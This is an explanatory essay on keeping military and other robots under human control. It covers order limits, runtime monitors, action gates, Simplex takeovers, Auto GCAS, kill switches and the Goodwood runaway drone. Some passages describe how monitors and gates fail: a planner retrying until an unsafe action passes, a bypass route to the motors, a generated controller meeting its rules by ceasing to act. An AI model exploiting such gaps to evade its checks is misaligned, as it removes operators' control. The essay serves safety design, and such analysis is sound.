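Suppose a robot recognises 90% of enemy vehicles and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area belong to the enemy, it will pick out 9 of those and about 10 others, so more than half of its targets will be wrong. If 500 belong to the enemy, it will pick out 450 of those and 5 others, so about 1% will be wrong. With a cap of three strikes, the commander should expect one or two wrong strikes in the first area and almost none in the second. The robot and its required score are the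 same in both areas, so a commander cannot choose a sensible score without knowing the mix of enemy and other vehicles there.

The remaining limits return the decision to a person. The commander can list events that suspend the robot's permission and require it to ask again, such as a civilian approaching the target. The commander can also set a time when the permission expires, even if nothing unusual has happened.

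### Who may change a limit?

Permission to use force could usefully follow a one-way rule like the one air defence uses for warning levels. The area air defence commander sets a baseline warning level for the whole force, and subordinate commanders may raise it in their own areas but may not lower it. The warning level governs how alert units are, not whether they may fire. For a robot, the supervisor or anyone above the supervisor in the chain of command could narrow its limits at once, but only the person who set a limit, or that person's superior, could widen it. The robot's software could refuse to act, but it could never extend its own area, cap or deadline.

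Tightening a limit can also lead to deaths. If a supervisor shrinks the operating area of a group of interceptor drones, an attack drone may get through to a city. A commander who relies on such a group should require supervisors to report any new restriction immediately, so that another unit can cover the gap.

When authority passes between units, each may think the other holds it, or both may try to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the unit handing over, the unit taking over, their subordinates and the next higher headquarters all to acknowledge a temporary transfer. If a ground control centre hands its sector to a radar aircraft, for example, they all acknowledge the change, and do so again when the centre takes the sector back. The new unit should not take over until it is ready.

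When command of a robot passes from one supervisor to another, the robot itself must also register whose commands to obey. During the handover, it should accept a stop command from either supervisor but reject any command to widen its limits. The handover should not restart the expiry time of the robot's permission, because two units could otherwise extend an old permission indefinitely by passing the robot back and forth.

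### A sample order

The hypothetical order below is for six wheeled robots guarding a fuel depot at night. Each can fire nets to catch small drones.

| Line of the order | What it permits |
|---|---|
| 1. Task: patrol the fence; follow and report intruders. | The robots may move and track without asking. This line gives no permission to use force. |
| 2. Targets: fire nets at drones under 10 kg. Use no force against people, vehicles or crewed aircraft, even to protect a robot. | Only small drones are targets. The last words remove the self-defence exception that weapons hold would leave open. |
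| 3. Area: inside the fence and below 60 metres, except over the staff car park. | The robots may film a drone outside this area but may not fire at it. |
| 4. Time: 22:00 to 02:00. Permission to fire ends every 30 minutes unless the duty officer renews it. | If the officer does not answer, the robots keep watching but may no longer fire. |
| 5. Number: four nets per half-hour for the whole group, and ten for the night. | Without the nightly total, the eight half-hours would allow 32 nets. |
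| 6. Confidence: one robot's radar and another's camera must both identify a drone, each with a score of at least 0.95. | No robot may fire on its own evidence. Using different sensors makes a shared error less likely. |
| 7. Ask again: if a person is within 20 metres of where the drone would fall, or if more than three drones appear at once. | The robots hold fire and send a request to the duty officer. |
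| 8. Changes: any guard on duty may stop or restrict the group. Only the duty officer may renew line 4. Only the base commander may widen a limit. | A guard can act at once on a worry, but a tired duty officer cannot loosen the rules at 01:00. |
| 9. Lost contact: keep watching and do not fire. | A robot out of contact cannot tell whether someone has restricted the order. |

At 23:10, two robots identify a drone 40 metres above the fuel tanks with nobody below. All the conditions hold, so one robot fires a net without asking. At 23:14, another drone hovers over the car park, and the robots only follow and report it. At 23:20, five drones cross the fence together. Line 7 requires the robots to stop and ask, although this is probably the attack the commander most wanted them to defeat.

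The commander might have written line 7 to avoid wasting nets on a flock of birds, but an enemy who learned of it could send four drones at a time to keep the robots from firing. If the drones were likely to carry bombs, it would be better to let the robots fire on all of them up to the cap and ask only when a person is underneath. Working through a few cases like this before release shows the commander what each line does, which is hard to see from reading the order.

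Line 5 also has a weakness, because it works only while the robots can share their counts of nets fired. If six robots each applied the limit of four separately, they could fire 24 nets in half an hour, which is another reason for line 9. Software on the robots must enforce every line, because no guard would be quick enough.

### Does approval survive when a formation scatters?

Just Security describes a hard case for advance approval, in which a tank formation scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. According to the article, letting the drones search for individual tanks would arguably break the link to the original human judgement, even inside the area they were sent to. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if their attacks then violated the laws of war.

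An approval to attack "that formation" should lapse when the formation no longer exists. Air defence crews sometimes use formation assessment, in which they apply the identity of one aircraft to others flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff liken this to "guilt by association" and warn that it increases the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Even this method requires the aircraft to keep positions from which they can support one another. Scattered tanks would not meet an equivalent condition, so their earlier grouping is weak evidence that a vehicle found later was one of them.

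The delay makes a drone much more likely to mistake another vehicle for its target. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 5 minutes it could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a quarter therefore cuts the search area to a sixteenth and reduces the number of other vehicles in it.

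The approval could still hold for a tank that a scout drone had tracked without a break, because the track connects it to a vehicle the commander approved. It could also hold if the commander had approved a wider set of targets at the start, such as up to six tanks of a given type inside a marked area before 14:30. The drones would then select the tanks, so under the Pentagon's definitions the commander would have released an autonomous weapon instead of a semi-autonomous one. That may be reasonable in a desert with no civilians, but the commander should make that choice before launch, with that area in mind.

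The commander can also specify in the order what the drones should do if the tanks scatter. For example, if the drones find fewer than six tanks within a kilometre of one another, they could send back pictures and request a new approval, then abandon the attack if approval doesn't arrive in time.

Circumstances have less time to change after the decision when a person chooses the target just before the strike. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. The drones could complete the attack after losing their radio link, but little could change in the time that remained.

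### What if the facts change after release?

A commander who approves an attack in advance relies on facts that may change before it happens. A tank crew may surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside the target. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it when activating a weapon that will find its own target. He reads the International Committee of the Red Cross as requiring operators to complete verification before launch. The two positions differ on when verification must happen, but both give reasons not to let a robot search for targets for hours on a single approval.

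Making approvals short and requiring renewal is a common-sense safeguard, but how well it works depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. If they change at random, once an hour on average, the chance that they have changed is about 28% when an approval is 20 minutes old and about 8% when it is 5 minutes old. If they change once a minute on average, as they might in a busy street, the chance that a 5-minute approval is out of date by the time it expires is more than 99%. Short expiry therefore gives useful protection against changes at a remote missile site but very little in a crowd, where only a check immediately before the strike could help.

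How long an advance assessment stays valid is also an open legal question, according to work from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Sari cites. A commander could initially base the expiry time on how quickly the target and the people around it can move, and shorten it when either is likely to move.

Frequent renewal could overload the supervisor if each robot in a large group needed separate approval. One approval for the whole group would avoid this, provided the robots were all working in similar conditions. Frequent renewal could also let an enemy stop an attack without shooting down any drones, by jamming the radio link until the permission expired. For a defensive system such as an interceptor, the commander may therefore accept a longer expiry but set a smaller area and stricter limits on target type.

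Renewal is also pointless if the supervisor presses "yes" out of habit. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, published one writer's proposed questions for a legal officer to ask before a commander approves an AI-recommended strike. One is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The questions are not Australian doctrine, but this one would be just as useful at each renewal.

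### Software that turns intent into orders

American forces generally pass weapons control statuses by voice or text chat instead of data link, so a person interprets each one. A robot needs orders that a program can apply, and writing them by hand for a hundred drones would be slow. Companies are developing software that could do much of this work. According to Just Security, the American company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI programs sort information and also plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Anduril says its Lattice software puts teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single operator. Combining such programs would let a commander state an aim in ordinary language and have software write the orders for each drone.

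This could save time, but ordinary language leaves much unsaid. If a commander says, "Keep the depot road clear until the convoy is through," the order doesn't specify whether the drones may only watch and warn, or may also block vehicles or attack them. It sets no cap on their actions, and if someone cancels the convoy, it never expires. A good subordinate would ask about these gaps, but a program might fill them with plausible guesses, which the commander might overlook because the finished order looked complete.

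Military commands that sound alike can have different effects. After "cease fire", a crew stops firing at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. After "hold fire", the crew must also stop those missiles from hitting, if technically possible. "Weapons hold" still allows self-defence. Software that treated these commands as synonyms could let a missile hit a friendly aircraft that the commander was trying to save. People make such mistakes too. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but a launcher in automatic mode fired.

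Errors can also occur when software divides an order among many drones. If a commander allows three strikes and the program copies that limit to each of 20 drones, the group could make 60. Each drone's order would look correct on its own, so the commander needs to see the total for the group.

One safeguard is to read the order back to the commander before release. The Cove proposes that an operator state an AI system's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. For drone orders, the readback should focus on what the software added, such as the area, cap and expiry it chose, because repeating the commander's own words would only confirm what the commander already meant. The drones should have no permission under any line the commander has not confirmed.

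The article also proposes a second approver for AI-recommended strikes that carry a high risk to civilians or rely on an ally's system, with a maximum delay set in advance. In its example, the commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer. A readback and a second opinion might just fit into that time. An interceptor crew may have only a few seconds, which is too short for either, so its orders have to be ready before the raid starts.

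The main advantage of prepared orders over improvised ones is that units can rehearse them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend preplanned responses for urgent decisions because units can develop, test and practise them beforehand. The OFFSET swarm commanders similarly chose prepared tactics from a menu. Software that selects a rehearsed order and fills in the place, time and number would keep most of the benefit of rehearsal. If the software composes a new kind of order, someone should at least run that order in a simulator first and check which targets the drones would attack.

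## What can check a robot's actions at the robot's own speed?

A program called a runtime monitor can check a robot's actions as fast as the robot takes them, if someone has already specified what to test. It compares the robot's behaviour with stated rules while the robot is operating, and may do so ten or a hundred times a second. It does not become less reliable during a long, uneventful shift. Whether it can prevent harm depends on how early it finds a problem and whether it can stop the command that causes it.

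### Turning a rule into a test

A program cannot apply an order such as "keep away from the fence" until someone defines "away". Engineers rewrite the order as a formal condition on what the robot measures or the commands it sends. They often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a version for measured values and time limits. In this logic, the fence order might become "the distance to the fence is always at least 2 metres", and an order to report intruders might become "whenever the camera detects a person, the robot sends a report within 5 seconds".

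The monitor can test the distance rule at every sensor reading, but it cannot declare a breach of the reporting rule until the 5 seconds have passed. A rule's wording therefore affects how soon anyone can know the robot has broken it.

Signal temporal logic also provides a margin, called robustness, by which the robot meets or breaks a rule. For the distance rule, the margin is the robot's smallest distance from the fence minus 2 metres. A smallest distance of 2.6 metres gives a margin of 0.6, and one of 1.5 metres gives −0.5. A true-or-false test would give the same result for a robot that kept to the limit by 5 centimetres and one that stayed 50 metres away. The margin lets engineers find a robot that is only just obeying its rules before it breaks one.

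### How early must the monitor act?

A predictive monitor estimates whether the robot will soon break a rule. Suppose a patrol vehicle is driving at 20 metres a second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If checking the rule and sending the command take 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels another 6 metres before it begins to slow. The monitor must therefore start its check at least 46 metres before the boundary.

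*distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + safety margin*

| Situation | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Act at least this far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| Half the speed | 3 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| Slippery ground that halves the braking | 6 m | 80 m | 86 m |
| A supervisor who takes 8 seconds, with no monitor | 160 m | 40 m | 200 m |

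The 8 seconds in the last row is the time the hypothetical ship's supervisor needed to notice an error, decide and send a command. The table includes no safety margin. If the vehicle's estimate of its own position could be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor would have to act at 49 metres instead of 46. The monitor must also assume the worst braking the road might allow, because it may not be able to measure how slippery the road is until the vehicle brakes.

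*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) applies the formula to a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. With a 0.25-second delay, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres, the monitor should not allow the movement, regardless of the planning software's confidence level.

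If a robot can turn or shares its space with people, the monitor needs to check more than a single distance. It can use reachability analysis, which calculates every position the robot could reach in the next few seconds and tests whether any of them breaks a rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes versions that finish within the computing time available on a moving robot.

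It makes sense for a monitor to look only slightly further ahead than the time the robot needs to stop. The vehicle in the example needs 4.3 seconds, including the delay. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second could move about 6 metres in any direction, but in half a minute they could move 45 metres. A monitor that tried to avoid every position the pedestrian might reach in half a minute would hardly let the vehicle move.

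Engineers can also set the margin from past forecasting errors. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the margin wide enough to contain a chosen share of outcomes, such as 95%. That percentage is reliable only if conditions resemble those in which engineers collected the errors, so an enemy could make it unreliable by deliberately behaving in a new way.

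### Handing control to a simpler program

Engineers can prove that a program for braking in a straight line works under stated conditions, but they usually cannot prove the same of software that drives through a town. Run-time assurance therefore lets a complex controller drive until a monitor finds that it is about to break a safety rule. A simple, verified controller then takes over. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha.

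According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the simple controller only has to keep the robot safe or bring it back to safety within a defined set of conditions. It does not have to be able to do the robot's job, so stopping would be enough for the patrol vehicle. But a proof that covers dry roads and speeds up to 20 metres a second does not guarantee safety on ice.

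The monitor must hand over control while the simple controller can still succeed. If it checks the vehicle's position every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle moves 2 metres between checks. Unless the 0.3-second delay already includes that wait, a monitor set to act at 46 metres might not trigger until 44, which is too late, so its threshold should be 48 metres.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex design for steering a mobile robot along a path. The complex controller had learned to steer by imitating examples. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults.

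They also note that cautious certification leads to unnecessary takeovers by the simple controller, because the complex one may operate only where engineers have certified that the simple one can recover. Their solution is to prepare several simple controllers and choose between them to suit the situation.

A safety filter, by contrast, adjusts each unsafe command instead of replacing the controller. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, or rapid corrections back and forth. A design that switches controllers could have a similar problem near its switching threshold. One remedy would be to take control when the vehicle is 48 metres from the boundary but return it only when the vehicle is at least 60 metres away.

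### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used a similar arrangement in American F-16 fighters since 2014, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. When the program predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it pulls the aircraft up. Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together, and that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. DefenceTalk reports that the U.S. Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

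The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the company counted later. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one survivor was a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration. A warning would not have helped him, because he was unconscious.

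Fighter Sweep describes a save in which the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet, or about 2,670 metres, while the aircraft was flying at 652 knots. The aircraft could have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. The recovery had to start high because the height needed to pull out of a dive grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. At 652 knots, or 335 metres a second, an aircraft pulling up at, say, five times the acceleration of gravity would follow a circle about 2.3 kilometres in radius. From a 60-degree dive, it would lose more than a kilometre of height before levelling out.

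The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but the laboratory helped develop the system. A count of saves also doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. Still, a dozen saves are good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service when a person could not have acted.

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy problem, however. The ground does not move, pulling up is nearly always the right response, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. A ship's gun has no equally safe response when its target might be a missile or an airliner, because firing could kill the passengers and holding fire could kill the crew. The system is therefore much better evidence for automatic braking and boundary-keeping than for automatic decisions to fire.

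### Detecting a breach and blocking an action

A monitor that only receives copies of a robot's commands can report a dangerous one but cannot stop it. To block a command, the monitor must sit between the software that issues it and the hardware that carries it out.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tested a blocking monitor for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. In their simulation, one program drove a wheeled robot and another moved its arm, and neither had complete information about the other's actions. The researchers added three rules: the robot could start driving only with its arm in one of two safe positions, and while it was driving, the arm could not start a new movement and the gripper could not open.

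In one trial, a robot picked up a box to carry it 5 metres. After 2 metres, another program sent the gripper a request to open. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but when the monitor blocked the request, the robot kept hold of the box and drove on. The researchers did not have to change the driving or arm software. They tested only two such conflicts, so the results show that blocking can work but not how reliable it is.

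The monitor can refuse a task that the driving software has not yet accepted. Once the software has accepted the task, the monitor must send a separate command to cancel it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out that suppressing a progress report at this stage only hides it from the program that requested the task, and the robot carries on. An operator's screen could likewise stop showing updates while the robot is still running.

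A monitor that rules on every proposed action before the robot commits to it is an action gate. The hypothetical robots guarding a fuel depot could use one with four responses:

- The gate **allows** a robot to fire a net at a small drone when every condition in the commander's order holds.
- It **alters** a command to drive round a blind corner at 3 metres a second, reducing the speed to 1.
- It **refuses** a shot at a drone over the staff car park, which is outside the permitted area.
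- It **escalates** a shot to the duty officer when someone is standing 15 metres from where the drone would fall.

Escalation works only if the robot has a safe way to wait, such as holding fire. Altering a command is usually sensible for speed or direction of travel but risky for a weapon, because moving the aim point could make the shot hit something nobody had approved. A weapon's gate should therefore normally only allow, refuse or escalate commands. Or lists fallback as a fifth response, in which a backup controller or a safe stop replaces the proposed action.

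A gate that enforces a shared cap must count each shot as soon as it gives permission. Suppose a group of robots may fire four nets and has fired three when two of them request permission at the same moment. If the gate counts only nets already fired, it will allow both shots and the group will fire five.

### Retries and delays

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft theoretical paper, examines what a gate can guarantee regardless of which software proposes the actions. One condition is that the software has no other route to the motors. A maintenance connection that bypasses the gate would violate this condition, even if nobody intended to misuse it.

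Retries also weaken the gate, because many planning programs respond to a refusal by proposing another action. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the gate wrongly passes each one 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. Even a planner with no malicious intent will eventually get an unsafe action through by retrying. If the errors always coincide, so that the gate passes either all of the proposals or none, retrying adds no risk.

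Wan and colleagues propose that the gate first compute the whole set of safe actions, then accept only proposals from that set. If the chance of any error in the set is 5%, the risk for that decision stays at or below 5% however many proposals the planner makes. Limiting retries would be a cruder safeguard.

The risk also builds up over a mission. Wan and colleagues' guarantee limits the total risk to the sum of the risks for each decision, plus an allowance for flaws in the safety design. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, the limit allows up to a 36% chance of a breach in that hour, before adding the allowance. The true risk may be much lower, but a gate with a very low risk per decision may still offer only a weak guarantee for a whole patrol.

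Checking also takes time. In a separate test with very short computing tasks, Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action when only one pair of programs was communicating. Across all settings tested, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. The largest run, of 400 actions, took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds more per action. The patrol vehicle would travel only 40 centimetres in that time, so the delay hardly affects a 46-metre stopping distance. It would matter more to a robot that makes hundreds of small decisions a second.

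These figures are probably too favourable for a real mission. The checking program in the test approved every action without evaluating any rules, and the actions ran one at a time. Because all messages share one connection to the checking program, simultaneous actions might have to queue, and the delay would be longest when the robot was busiest. Engineers should base the boundary calculation on a guaranteed upper limit for the delay, since the longest delays could be far above the median.

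### What do engineers use in practice?

Many developers were using much simpler methods when researchers last surveyed them. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from April to June 2019 of people who develop autonomous systems, most commonly in the space industry. Thirty-four answered the questions about monitoring during operation.

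The most common method was checking that values stayed within set ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that a command had produced its intended result (16%). When the monitor found a problem, the most common response was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%). The system acted by itself in 16% of answers and adapted its mission in 14%. Only 3% involved taking control away from the operator.

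Respondents could choose several answers, yet the percentages for each question add up to about 100, so they may be shares of all answers rather than of respondents. Either way, about half of the responses depended on a person. Relying on a person may be reasonable for a spacecraft with hours to spare, but it would not stop the patrol vehicle in time, and an F-16 pilot who has lost consciousness cannot take control.

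The sample is small, and practice may have changed a lot since 2019. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, which is now much more common in robots. The researchers are repeating the survey. Until newer figures appear, a buyer should not assume that a robot described as "monitored" has more than range checks and an alert on a screen.

### When a program obeys its rules but fails its task

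A robot can satisfy every formal rule and still not do what its designers wanted. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that generates a robot's high-level control program directly from formal rules. Engineers call the generated program a supervisor, although no person is involved.

One set of rules for a simulated delivery robot required it to finish its delivery, assuming that any movement it still had to make would eventually succeed. The generated program stopped trying to move, which made that assumption false and removed the requirement to deliver anything. The robot could keep trying to put an object down forever. The designers had not ruled this out, so the program was formally correct.

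Conner and colleagues caught the fault with an audit that traces every state the program can reach and checks for dead ends and for loops from which the robot can never reach its goal. The audit rejected all 44 programs generated from this type of specification, so the software did not build a working controller from them. Neither the size of the programs nor the time needed to generate them had clearly indicated the fault.

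The audit takes place before the robot operates, so it complements a runtime monitor but cannot replace one. Going from rules to a finished program took about 0.2 seconds for a simple coffee-making example. For the delivery robot, it took about 2.5 to 10.5 minutes on average when the rules allowed a valid program. A commander who changed a robot's rules during a fight might therefore wait too long for a new program. Generating and auditing programs for likely rule changes in advance would be safer.

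### False alarms and shared failures

A monitor that checks frequently can raise too many false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose a monitor checks a robot ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. One robot would produce a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, but a group of 50 would produce 18 an hour. A supervisor who had to investigate every alarm would have just over three minutes for each and no time for other work.

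The monitor could wait for three bad readings in a row before acting. At ten checks a second, this adds 0.2 seconds, during which the patrol vehicle travels 4 metres, so the monitor would have to start acting 50 metres from the boundary instead of 46. Waiting filters out brief errors, such as a flicker in a radar return, but doesn't help with mud on a lens, which affects every reading.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the monitor does in response to an alarm. A guard robot that stops unnecessarily loses a few seconds. A lorry that brakes hard in a convoy may cause a crash, and an interceptor that holds fire may let a bomb through. Engineers should set the threshold for each response separately, because a reading that justifies slowing down may not justify an emergency stop.

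A monitor can also fail at the same time as the robot. If each misjudges one situation in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one situation in a million. If a tenth of the robot's errors come from a camera that the monitor also uses, both will be wrong in at least one situation in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

In a warehouse example, Or describes how such a failure could pass every check. The robot is told to move to a particular pallet, but its map is out of date and makes an aisle look safer than it is. The planner proposes a shortcut through that aisle. A check on the instruction finds nothing wrong, because moving to a pallet is harmless. The motor controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. No component reports a fault before the robot sets off, so Or calls this a silent failure. A gate could prevent it by testing the evidence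 as well as the action, for example by refusing to rely on a map more than a few seconds old.

A second copy of the robot's software cannot reliably check the first, because both have the same faults. According to *GURU*, experience with digital controls in nuclear power has shown that such shared software faults are the main concern when several systems fail together. The established defence is to use different designs. For a robot, that could mean a monitor written by another team, running on another computer and using radar where the robot uses a camera. This costs more, and both teams could still make the same mistake if they worked from the same faulty specification.

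### Learned controllers and software updates

Many newer robots use neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Manganaris and colleagues explain that these networks are hard to interpret, can behave poorly in unfamiliar conditions and can be fooled by deliberately misleading inputs. Run-time assurance is attractive for such robots because engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.

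In principle, they could then replace the neural network without repeating the safety proof. Wan and colleagues show that this works under their conditions, even if someone replaces the network with a hostile program during a mission. But an update may change something the proof assumed. Suppose an update raises the patrol vehicle's top speed from 20 to 25 metres a second. It would then need 70 metres to stop, so a monitor with a fixed threshold of 46 metres would act too late.

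In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested updates to a simulated robot arm over six rounds. When the system installed each new version without checking it, 60% of activations were unsafe by the final round. When new versions first had to pass a series of compatibility checks, none were unsafe. The checks reduced performance slightly, from 72.9% of tasks completed to 67.4%.

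Tests in isolation missed some faults that appeared only when the researchers ran the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one act. Returning to the earlier version worked in 79.8% of the cases where the arm's behaviour deteriorated after an update, which is too unreliable to be an armed robot's main protection against a bad update. After an update, units should repeat the boundary calculation and test the gate again before the robot's next mission.

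### Can a monitor recognise a lawful target?

A monitor can keep a robot behind a boundary because the robot can measure its own position and the boundary's. No sensor directly measures whether a person is taking part in the fighting or trying to surrender. As Or points out, a safety filter works only when engineers can express the action, the situation and the limits in a form the filter can evaluate. They could write a test for "a person holding a rifle-shaped object, with a score of at least 0.95", but it could also match a farmer carrying a rifle or a soldier who wants to surrender and has not yet put his rifle down.

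Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any gate, however good its software. Imagine two situations that call for opposite decisions. Let *a* be the chance that the gate wrongly permits the action in the first, and *b* the chance that it wrongly withholds it in the second. Let *d* measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the data always tell them apart. Then:

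*a + b + d ≥ 1*

The theorem concerns robot control in general, but it could apply to distinguishing a fighter who is crouching to shoot from one who is crouching because he is wounded. Suppose *d* is 0.2 and the gate may wrongly permit no more than 5% of attacks on the wounded man. Then *b* must be at least 0.75, so the gate would also block at least three-quarters of the attacks it should allow. If the two men looked identical to the sensors, it would block at least 95% of them. A better sensor or a closer look could lower these minimums, but better software using the same data could not.

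A gate can still refuse many attacks that are clearly forbidden. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing filters focus on local dangers such as collisions. Its framework instead checks whether a high-level command would keep a vehicle out of restricted areas and leave it able to complete its mission. The same approach could enforce the area, deadline, number of shots and list of protected buildings that a commander sets before release.

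An attack that passed all these tests would be within the commander's limits, but its target could still be unlawful. A person has to judge whether the target is lawful, either just before the strike or when deciding what the robot may attack at all. The order for the depot robots avoids this problem by excluding people as targets, so the gate mainly has to check distances, heights, times and counts.

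## How can a robot be stopped, and what should it do when contact is lost?

A supervisor can usually stop a distant robot only by radio, and the radio link may already have failed. Jamming, a hill, a flat battery or a wrong setting can break the link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a robot will do when it receives no messages.

### Stop commands and renewed permission

A robot can run until it receives a stop command, or it can run only while someone keeps renewing its permission. Some trains use the second arrangement and brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle. The two arrangements differ most when the link fails, because a robot waiting for a stop command will keep running.

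The patrol vehicle drives at 20 metres a second and needs 4 seconds to brake. Suppose jamming blocks its link for a minute, and 10 seconds in, the supervisor learns that there are people on the road ahead. In the second arrangement, each permission lasts 7 seconds.

| During a minute of jamming | If the supervisor wants the vehicle to stop | If the supervisor wants it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| It runs until it receives a stop command | It drives on for 50 seconds, or another kilometre | It finishes the patrol |
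| It runs only while someone renews its permission | It stops within 11 seconds of losing contact | It also stops within 11 seconds, and abandons the patrol |

The vehicle cannot determine which column applies, because it receives nothing in either case. An enemy can exploit both arrangements, since jamming keeps the first vehicle going and stops the second.

Whether a robot should need renewed permission to continue, or continue until it receives a stop command, depends on which mistake does more harm. If driving on against the supervisor's wishes is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning a patrol the supervisor wanted to continue, requiring renewed permission is better whenever the chance that the supervisor wants the robot to stop is above about 1 in 1,000. For a camera drone over open sea, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, and a stop command would usually be enough.

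Permissions for different actions can also expire at different times. If an enemy jams the depot robots, they lose only their permission to fire, so the enemy gains less than if jamming shut them down completely.

### How long should a permission last?

The length of each permission largely determines how long a robot can act on authority that someone has withdrawn. The worst case occurs when the supervisor withdraws authority just after a renewal goes out, and jamming blocks every later message:

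*longest time acting on withdrawn authority = length of permission + clock error + time to stop*

With a 7-second permission, a clock error of 0.1 seconds and 4 seconds of braking, the patrol vehicle could keep moving for 11.1 seconds after the last renewal is sent and travel about 180 metres. The 7 seconds must run from when the control station sends the renewal. If they ran from when the vehicle received it, a renewal delayed for half a minute by a congested network could restore a permission the supervisor had already withdrawn.

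A short permission causes unnecessary stops when the link is poor but still working. Suppose the station sends a renewal every 2 seconds, each message arrives within a second, and one in ten is lost at random. Three renewals can arrive before a permission expires, so the vehicle stops whenever three in a row are lost, which happens about 1.6 times an hour. A 13-second permission would leave time for six renewals and reduce unnecessary stops to about one in 600 hours, but the vehicle could then keep acting for 17 seconds after its authority was withdrawn.

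If the permission still lasts 7 seconds but a renewal is sent every second, the vehicle also has six chances to receive one, and it would stop unnecessarily about once in 300 hours. Designers should therefore set the length of the permission by how much harm the robot could do in that time, then send renewals often enough to keep unnecessary stops rare. Real interference tends to come in bursts, so these stops would be more frequent than calculated here.

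The station has to send these renewals automatically because nobody can press a button every second all night. They show only that the station and the link work, and would continue if the supervisor fell asleep. A person must therefore also send a slower renewal, as the depot duty officer does every half-hour. The officer's renewal is not enough by itself. If a robot with no shorter timer lost contact a minute after the officer renewed, it could still fire during the remaining 29 minutes, even if the officer changed their mind.

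### The runaway drone at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 an Australian company, Alauda Racing, flew a 95-kilogram racing drone before about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. According to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the pilot lost control about 65 seconds after take-off. The company had designed the drone to level itself and keep its last throttle setting if it lost its radio link, and that setting made it climb.

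A colleague beside the pilot tried the kill switch, which should have stopped the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

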